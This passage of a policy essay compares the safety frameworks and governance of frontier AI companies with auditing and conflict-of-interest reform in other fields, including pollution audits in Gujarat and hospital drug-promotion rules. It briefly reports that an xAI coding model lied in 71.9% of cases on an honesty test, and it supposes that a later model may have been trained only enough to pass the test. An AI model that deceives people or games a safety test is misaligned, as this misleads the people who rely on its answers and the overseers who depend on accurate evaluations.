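In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, AI companies made a joint promise of their own. The UK government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May, with 16 initial signatories from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, companies without a safety framework promised to publish one before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

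TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that each company's framework had to set out when a severe risk would become intolerable and how the company would keep the risk below that point. If its safeguards could not do so, the company would "not develop or deploy" the model. This commitment goes further than any in Responsible Care, whose members never promised to close a plant. But the AI commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own limits, as each chemical company did.

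By December 2025 four more companies had signed, and METR counted 12 that had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. That left eight signatories without one, ten months after the deadline. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, had covered only three frameworks, so most of the 12 came after Seoul. The promise made there probably prompted some of them. New laws in Europe and California later gave companies another reason to publish.

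The central Seoul promise, to stop development or deployment, could change a safety decision in a way that publishing a framework alone does not. In METR's inventory, nine of the 12 published frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. These six companies were half of those that had published a framework and fewer than a third of all signatories. Cohere's framework had neither. Anthropic has since dropped its core commitment to pause.

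### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the same 12 companies' frameworks in much more detail. The researchers, at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, drew up 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

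The criteria fall into four groups. For each group, the table gives the median score and the score of an imaginary company that matched the best framework on every criterion.

| What the framework should cover | Median | Best practice of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks, including unfamiliar ones | 16% | 47% |
| Setting limits on risk and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
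| Governance: who decides, who checks and who is told | 20% | 75% |

The imaginary company would score 54% overall. That is the plain average of its four scores, so the groups seem to carry about equal weight.

Governance has the widest gap between the median and the best practice. Companies also have the least excuse for falling short here, because writing down who can veto a release takes no new science. Most frameworks left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies also avoided firm commitments on the decisions that would set them back most, using phrases such as "may consider" for pausing development.

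The low totals depend on the choice of standard. Stelling and colleagues took theirs from industries that have managed risk for decades, and based it largely on earlier work by one of the team, Siméon Campos. The comparison between companies is more informative, because each practice in the right-hand column had already been accepted by at least one competitor.

More importantly, the scores measure what companies wrote, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not match what they do. Responsible Care's members had adopted all of its codes, so a score based on their documents would have put them far ahead of cleaner firms that had not joined.

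Stelling and colleagues mention two other ratings that look beyond the text, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The Index uses 33 indicators across six areas of company practice. Neither rating can draw on data as reliable as an emissions register. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts, concluded that outside checks on whether companies comply with their frameworks were still limited. Much of what outsiders know about how companies behave therefore comes from individual disputes.

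### Four disputes about conduct

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later, when the public was already using it. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model beforehand and that the report would come with general availability. It published the report before then. Google alone decided that the experimental label justified the delay. The late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, but it meant that outsiders couldn't question them before release.

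A later dispute concerned whether Google had to test again at all. Gallagher describes this case and several others in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that makes many of the allegations itself. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further tests and found the model safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which is plausible but not established. If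 Google ran the extra tests, the framework may have prompted them, but it is impossible to tell without their dates and results.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed the Seoul deadline. In February 2025 it published a draft that Gallagher describes as mostly placeholders, and the fuller version came in August, six months late. That version contained an unusually clear rule: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company replied that the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

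This is one of the clearest failures in the public record. xAI had set a limit in advance, and it released the model even though the model was well over that limit. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, one point under the limit. The rule may by then have led xAI to make its models more honest, or xAI may have trained the model just far enough to pass. It is impossible to tell which from the score alone, although a result so close to the limit is suspicious.

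In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High risk for cyberattacks under its *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project alleged that this rating should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In its safety report for the model, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It also said that it had no robust way to measure that ability.

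Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and found no ambiguity. Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguard may never come into force, because it depends on an ability nobody can measure well. The framework had some bearing on the release, since OpenAI said it had activated the safeguards associated with the cyber rating. But OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it also decided what the rule meant when the rule could have required more. Responsible Care's members had the same freedom when they assessed their own progress.

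### What California's law adds

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. As METR quotes it, a large developer of frontier models must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, whether or not it signed the Seoul commitments. The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds and tests models against them, and must cover models that only the company's own staff use. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

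An executive who wants to skip a test now has to consider legal risk as well as the company's reputation. Staff who object can point to a legal duty, which Google's employees could not do when the company removed its weapons pledge. Gallagher gives Anthropic's reported revenue as nearly $20 billion a year, or more than $2 million an hour, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than half an hour's revenue. A public finding that it broke the law would probably deter a company with a profitable model ready to release more than the fine would.

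SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. It requires the developer to have thresholds but does not specify where they should be. It provides no independent check on whether the developer followed its framework, and it does not prevent the developer from weakening its commitments later. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks the lack of detailed rules is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the right standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules but objects to companies writing them. She points to American accounting, where an expert body sets the standards under a federal regulator's supervision.

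Making a company's commitments enforceable also gives it a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to comply with the law. According to Gallagher, it defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed commitments stayed in a voluntary policy that the law didn't cover. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would probably find that it had complied, much as a chemical company with easy targets could pass its audit.

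To prove a breach of SB 53's framework duty, the state would need to show that a developer had departed from its own written framework, not just that an incident was dangerous. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, the outcome could depend on whether a court accepted that OpenAI's wording was ambiguous.

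## Independent review: the pollution auditors of Gujarat

Even a rule that carries a fine does little if nobody reliably reports violations. Outside auditors are supposed to report them, but an auditor who depends on the company for work has a reason to report good news. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when companies can no longer choose or pay their auditors. They ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and measured the effects on auditors' reports and on pollution.

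### Audits for less than the cost of the measurements

Since 1996 a court order had required factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired an audit firm, which visited in three seasons, took measurements and sent its report to the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the court barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

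All sides thought the system worked badly. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably made up at least some of their readings. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review. Industry had gone to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them.

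The experiment covered 473 factories, most of them textile plants, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group. Under the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.

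In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The formula covered water pollutants, such as suspended solids and ammonia nitrogen, and the air pollutants sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particulate matter (dust and soot).

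### What the two groups of auditors reported

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at a sample of control factories, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit. The figures for all pollutants are approximate because they combine several of the paper's estimates.

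| Readings | Factory hired the auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Particulates just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |

The colleges found 59% of control factories above the particulate limit, while the factories' own auditors reported only 7% above it. If the factories had really been just under the limit because they spent no more on cleaning than the law requires, the colleges would have found them there too.

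Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the factories falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. Assigned auditors did so for about 5%, a fall of roughly 80%. The assigned auditors still reported too many particulate readings just under the limit, so the new system did not end false reporting.

The improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two groups and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a factory that had not chosen it.

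### Which factories cut their pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories again. Factories under the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories). For biochemical oxygen demand, which measures how much oxygen a factory's waste will use up in a river, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the entire legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

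Since the researchers picked the factories at random, the control group shows roughly what the others would have done under the old system. The new system therefore changed the factories' behaviour, though the size of the change is uncertain because the estimate depends heavily on a few extremely dirty control factories. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had a record of violations and their other samples were also bad.

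The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This makes sense given how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases. It did so in under 40% of cases for readings between two and five times the limit, and in more than 70% for readings above ten times the limit.

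A hypothetical factory has a true oxygen demand of 330 milligrams per litre, 11 times the limit. An auditor hired by the factory reports 28, so the regulator sees a legal reading and the factory changes nothing. An assigned auditor expects that a college may repeat the measurement and reports about 330. If a severe penalty would cost the factory 2 million rupees and the risk of one is above 70%, its expected loss is more than 1.4 million. For 500,000 rupees, the factory can cut the reading to 120 and its expected loss to below 800,000. It pays for the cleanup because that saves more than it costs, but its pollution is still four times the legal limit.

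A second factory has a true reading of 40, which its assigned auditor also reports accurately. But its risk is below 10%, so its expected loss is under 200,000 rupees. If a cleanup would again cost 500,000 rupees, the factory does nothing. The experiment's results were similar, with reductions only among roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings.

### Why the experiment can't single out one reform

Each factory in the treatment group got all four changes, so the comparison with the control group measures only their combined effect. Testing every combination would have taken 16 groups of about 30 factories each, too few per group to give meaningful estimates.

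Some of the changes probably depend on one another. If a central fund pays auditors but factories still choose them, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment is not enough if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring. Higher pay without checks gives auditors more money for the same invented readings, or more to share with the client.

The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that assigned auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. Nobody randomised the timing, so something else could have changed that year. Auditors in the control group also reported more accurately after a college had recently checked their work, which suggests that rechecking has an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

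### Later evidence on inspections and auditors

In a second experiment alongside the first, the researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that this increased compliance only slightly. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all factories got less than one visit. The random visits turned up fewer extreme violators. Simulations based on the experiment suggest that a visit the regulator chooses cuts pollution three times as much as a random one. Picking the reviewer at random seems to help, but the reviewer should be free to look where problems are likely.

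The best evidence on random assignment by itself comes from Italy, where mayors used to choose the professionals who audited their towns' budgets. From 2012, the government assigned these auditors by lottery as each auditor's three-year term ended. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with towns that had not yet switched. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Towns' net budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mostly because they collected more of the property tax people owed.

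The Italian reform included no new bonus for accuracy, so changing how auditors are chosen seems to be enough to change decisions in some settings. The effect was larger where the mayor's last auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for another, which suggests that reappointment was part of the problem. The gains came from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. The Italian auditors also advised towns during budget preparation, so their job was closer than a pollution auditor's to that of a reviewer working inside an AI company. The study is a working paper and is not based on a randomised experiment with a permanent control group, but the order in which towns switched was unrelated to their finances.

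Requiring a company to change auditors regularly looks less promising. Gujarat's old rules already made a factory switch audit firms after three years, and auditors filed false reports anyway. The factory chose the next firm, so a reputation for leniency still helped audit firms win clients. Because the rule applied to every factory, the experiment cannot show whether the reports would have been even worse without it.

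Gujarat's regulator adopted the main reforms. Its revised scheme of January 2015 provided for random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, an account by 3ie, which supported the experiment. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs a central fund so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

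Reforms like these can be hard to keep. In December 2019, large Italian municipalities regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committees. Vannutelli describes this as a partial reversal that they won during negotiations with the national government over money.

### From factories to AI models

The conflict of interest applies most directly to AI. A reviewer who hopes for another contract from an AI company has the same reason to be lenient as an audit firm in Surat. Disclosing the contract would not remove that reason, as Gujarat's reforms largely did. The problem is not limited to small firms doing cheap work. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

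Rechecking could also work, and it would be easier in one way because a stored version of a model stays the same, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. A second team could therefore repeat the tests on the same model. But a company releases only a few frontier models a year, so the second team would have to repeat a sample of the tests within each review. It would also need to confirm that the version it tested was the one the company released.

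Paying reviewers of AI models for accuracy would be much harder. In Gujarat, the colleges and the auditors measured the same pollutants with the same technology and standard procedures, so the second reading was a fair check on the first. But the result of a test for dangerous abilities depends partly on how long and how skilfully the testers try. If a reviewer found a dangerous ability that the second team missed, a formula like Gujarat's would count the reviewer's better result as an error and could cut the reviewer's pay.

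Unlike the factories in Gujarat, which did not set their own legal limits, AI companies mostly set their own capability thresholds. An honest auditor might therefore report that a model is below a threshold that is itself too high. Companies also argue about when their rules apply, as xAI did when it exempted a coding model from its honesty limit. Similarly, between 26% and 36% of the Gujarat factories in each group submitted no audit in a given year, often claiming that they were not eligible. The new system did not get more factories to submit audits.

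Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two groups, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it needed. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for severe risks. A lottery among three or four of them would offer little protection, because each could expect to be assigned the same company again soon. Learning how an AI company works also takes much longer than a day's visit to a factory. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client takes a long time to understand.

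The most important difference is that Gujarat had a regulator that acted against polluters. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the factories in the sample had their utilities disconnected at least once, so owners had good reason to fear an accurate report. Factories only slightly above the limit had little to fear, and they seem to have changed very little. An AI company is in a similar position to those factories if its reviewers can only advise and no regulator acts on what they find. A review might still change the company's decision by uncovering a danger that its executives didn't know about. The Gujarat experiment is little guide to how often that would happen, because factory owners could usually find out how much they polluted without an auditor.

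## Conflict-of-interest rules: drug promotion at teaching hospitals, and money at AI companies

Gujarat's reform stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, which removed much of the auditors' reason to please them. Most professions start with an easier step, requiring people to disclose payments rather than banning them. For example, doctors declare consulting fees from drug companies, and scientists list their funders in their papers. AI companies need to know whether disclosure is enough, because many of the people who decide whether to release a model own shares that could rise in value if it is released.

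### What disclosure does to advice

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Participants called estimators guessed how much money a jar held and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on an adviser who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when their estimator guessed accurately, while others earned more when their estimator guessed high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Only some estimators learned about this conflict of interest before they guessed.

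Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they had no conflict, about $20 when they had a hidden conflict, and about $24 when the estimator knew about the conflict. The estimators' own guesses averaged roughly $14, $17 and $18, respectively. Estimators who knew about the conflict subtracted more from the advice, but the advisers had raised their suggestions by more than that. The advisers therefore gained from disclosure, while the estimators' guesses became less accurate.

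In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel that she has been fair by warning the listener, and so feel freer to push her own interest.

The players in these short games were strangers with no reputation to protect, and other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reviewed the conflicting findings and sided with the pessimists. They argued that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Medical bias is harder to correct because a doctor may sincerely believe in the drug she recommends. The same is probably true of an AI executive who owns shares and believes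 that a model is safe. Even if the board knows about her shares, it doesn't know how much to discount her opinion.

The best reply to Cain and colleagues comes from three experiments that Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein published in 2014. Loewenstein was one of Cain's co-authors, and the experiments put real money at stake. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Conflict* describes the second, in which some advisers could choose how they were paid. They could profit only when the client did, or take a more lucrative arrangement that paid them at the client's expense. Most took the lucrative arrangement when nobody would disclose it, but far fewer did when disclosure was mandatory. Sah and Loewenstein argue that people dislike looking biased, so they avoid the conflict so that they have nothing to declare.

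The two results are compatible. Advisers in the coin experiment could not refuse the conflict, so disclosure could only affect how they behaved under it. Disclosure seems useful when people can still turn the money down. An outside evaluator who would have to announce a consulting contract with an AI company can refuse it, but a founder's shares are much harder to avoid, and everyone already knows about them.

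Evidence from medicine is similarly mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research on a Massachusetts disclosure law, after which doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions for generic versions also fell, so doctors were not simply moving away from the brands that companies promote. A 2010 federal law that made drug companies publish their payments to doctors had little effect on the average payment, and companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors. State disclosure laws reduced payments to doctors who accepted less than $100 and increased payments to those who accepted more. Doctors who received little seem to have stopped taking payments, while those with the largest conflicts continued.

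### Keeping drug representatives away from doctors

Many American teaching hospitals went further and limited the conflict itself. Drug companies send sales representatives to doctors' offices to promote particular drugs, often with meals, small gifts and free samples. Hospitals began to ban the gifts and restrict the visits. Larkin, Loewenstein and colleagues published a large study of these policies in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2017.

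The researchers followed 2,126 physicians at 19 teaching hospitals in five states and compared them with 24,593 similar physicians whom the policies did not cover. The data covered prescriptions for 262 drugs in eight classes from 2006 to 2012. The researchers measured how prescribing changed in each group after a hospital introduced its policy, then subtracted the change among the comparison physicians from the change among the hospital's physicians. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a cheaper generic reaching the market.

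Before the policies, a promoted drug had an average market share of 19.3% among the hospitals' physicians. The policies were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points, or roughly a twelfth of that share. Unpromoted drugs gained 0.84 points. So most prescriptions for promoted drugs continued as before. The effect is still worthwhile, because physicians write millions of prescriptions and a representative's visit is a fairly weak influence to begin with.

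The details of the policy mattered. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven hospitals that restricted gifts, limited representatives' access and specified how they would enforce the rules. It changed significantly at only one of the eight hospitals that left out at least one of these elements. Enforcement can't explain the whole difference, because the hospitals with all three elements also had stricter rules. But a rule is unlikely to work if staff don't know about it. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that fewer than half of the clinical scientists interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their institution's policy on conflicts.

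*Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a review of research on drug promotion, overstates Larkin's result by describing it as "a direct causal link". Hospitals chose their own policies and when to adopt them, and a hospital that was turning against drug companies might also have started teaching its doctors to prescribe generics. The comparison group cannot correct for that teaching if it happened only at the hospitals with policies. Larkin's study also measured what physicians prescribed, not whether their patients were better off.

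*Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, also found that doctors adopted new drugs more slowly where institutions or laws restricted promotion. One of its high-quality studies suggested that restricting gifts reduced the use of new drugs more than requiring disclosure did. Slower adoption isn't always good for patients, since some new drugs are better than the old ones and drug representatives give doctors information as well as gifts.

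An AI company that barred everyone with a financial stake from its release committee would also lose expertise, because the engineers who know a model best usually own shares in the company. Those shares are worth far more than a doctor's free meal, so removing such stakes could have a larger effect than the hospital rules did. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would be difficult to measure because a company makes only a handful of major release decisions a year, too few to detect a shift of one or two percentage points.

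### Who gains when a model is released

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, which it filed before selling shares to the public, makes its founders' financial interests unusually clear. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven founders held between 241.4 million and 245.3 million shares on 30 September, including some stock options. All seven would therefore gain or lose almost equally if the share price changed, and none can act as a financially neutral check on the others.

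The founders have also pledged to give away most of this wealth, 80% of their equity according to a summary in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge weakens the selfish reason to rush a release, but someone who plans to give a fortune to good causes may still want it to be as large as possible.

Shares give ordinary staff a financial interest too. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that in November 2023, OpenAI employees with valuable equity joined investors in the campaign that reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. They may have had other reasons to want him back, and moving fast doesn't always make equity more valuable. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on 30 November 2026, the day it announced a delay to its next model, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next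 AI model*. Tech Trenches, a blog that doubts the company's motives, noted that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise.

A bonus for meeting a launch date would create a sharper conflict. An engineer who reports a fault the week before launch could lose the bonus even if the delay does the company no harm. Companies seldom publish pay terms, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the people who test or review a model get such bonuses. A company could remove the conflict cheaply by paying testers and reviewers the same whether or not the model launches.

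Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic and sell it the computing power it needs to train and run its models. Google owned roughly 14% of Anthropic in June 2026, under a contract that capped its stake at 15%, and Fortune (2026) reported estimates that put Amazon's share in the mid-to-high teens. At Anthropic's valuation at the time, $965 billion, each stake was worth at least about $135 billion. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report on the prospectus quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

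Google and Amazon therefore gain twice when Anthropic grows. They hold a class of shares without general voting rights, so they can't vote for a faster release. But the contracts still put pressure on Anthropic, and would even if every investor wanted the company to be careful. If it withholds a finished model for three months, it loses three months of sales but still has to pay for the computing.

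Directors can also have interests outside the company. Anthropic's board committee on safety and risk consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An outside job can create a conflict, for example if the director's own firm is waiting for early access to the model under review. But a director who does not depend on Anthropic for a living may also find it easier to object.

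### When a director has to step aside

The usual remedy for a director's conflict of interest is recusal, in which the director takes no part in the decision. OpenAI adopted a form of recusal in 2019, when it created a subsidiary that could pay returns to investors. It announced that only a minority of its directors could hold financial stakes in the subsidiary, and that only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission. If OpenAI had applied this rule to a disputed release, directors with no financial stake in the outcome would have made the decision. But someone first had to recognise that the release posed such a conflict, and OpenAI did not announce who would make that judgement.

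When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that directors of the new company would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. The commitment does not restrict the shares directors may own. It also applies to the board, while the *Preparedness Framework* leaves ordinary release decisions to the chief executive.

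Ordinary company law does little about conflicts of interest that arise from shareholdings. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such corporations must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware's statute, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in striking that balance. A founder on the board who owns 240 million shares can therefore vote on whether safety is worth a loss of revenue, and her shares alone do not count as a conflict.

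Anthropic's risk disclosures to investors protect buyers of its shares, and they may protect the company in court if a cautious decision later costs those buyers money. They do not change what anybody at the company gains from a release. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted nearly 100 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* relays a warning that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes another, that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose.

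The closest thing to a visible effect of a conflict rule at either company is a resignation. Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board in May 2026, "presumably" over a conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). If so, the conflict changed who sat on the board, but there is no sign that it changed a decision about a model. His departure was also awkward because he held one of the seats that Anthropic reserves for people chosen by outsiders.

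### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Those seats belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023. Recusal removes a conflicted person from a single vote, whereas the Trust is designed to give people with no financial stake in the company a lasting say over who sits on its board. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic intends the trustees to be financially disinterested, so they should not profit from a particular launch, though a trustee who wants to keep the post might still avoid a dispute that could end it.

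Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, chairs the Trust. The other trustees have included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. More recent appointees are Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has a background in law and international affairs, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. In thezvi's view, the Trust now looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Trustees without technical knowledge can be neutral and still depend on Anthropic's managers to tell them how dangerous a model is.

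Anthropic's prospectus divides money and control among five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Share in profits | Voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One vote per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Google, Amazon and other partners | Yes | None in general |
| F | The seven founders jointly | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Other employees | No | Limited matters only |
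| T | The Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

The single Class F share carries no right to profits, but the founders who vote it also own many Class A shares. The trustees are the only people in the table who have substantial power over the board and, by design, no financial stake in the company.

The trustees' power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or veto a release. A spokesperson said much the same to TheWrap in 2023, adding that the Trust could not remove any other employee (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). If the trustees thought a planned release was reckless, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with people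 who would overrule management. That might work against a long-running policy, but it would probably be too slow to stop a release planned for the following week. Anthropic does have to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would give the trustees some time to respond.

Even the Trust's board majority depends on the Trust filling its seats. In early October 2026, the Trust had the right to choose directors for four of the board's seven seats, but it had left Kreps's old seat empty for about five months. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others: Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and a director elected by investors. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so if the board had split along those lines over a release that Amodei supported, he could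 have cast the deciding vote.

The Trust's power to elect most of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. This exempts it from an ordinary safeguard, the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trustees still choose most directors, but an executive with a large shareholding now helps pick candidates for the other seats.

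### Who can overrule the trustees

A rule that gives power to people without a financial stake is weaker if people with one can cancel it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers and published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes three ways to amend the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. Until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, they could instead agree on one with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a failsafe, and the required majority was due to rise as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

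The 2026 prospectus shifted this power towards insiders. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. An employee's votes on such matters depend almost entirely on how many shares she has pledged to charity, so the employees with the most say have given up at least part of their personal gain. The founders' votes have no such condition. Google and Amazon have less power than investors of their size normally would. The arrangement protects the trustees quite well from outside shareholders who want faster growth, but much less well from the people who run the company.

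An override could matter even if nobody uses it. Trustees who expect to lose a confrontation may accept less than they want, and executives who expect the trustees to object may drop a plan before proposing it. The public would see no evidence of either. Loops found no override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which the company had not published by early October.

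None of these public accounts connects the Trust to a decision to train, release or withhold a model. The November 2026 delay would have been a natural occasion to mention such a connection, but Nolan's report describes no role for the Trust. Amodei called the delay proactive and said it would give Anthropic time to improve security and alignment. The trustees, or the directors they chose, may have pressed for it in private.

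## Escalation: the shuttle Columbia, company hotlines and AI staff who object

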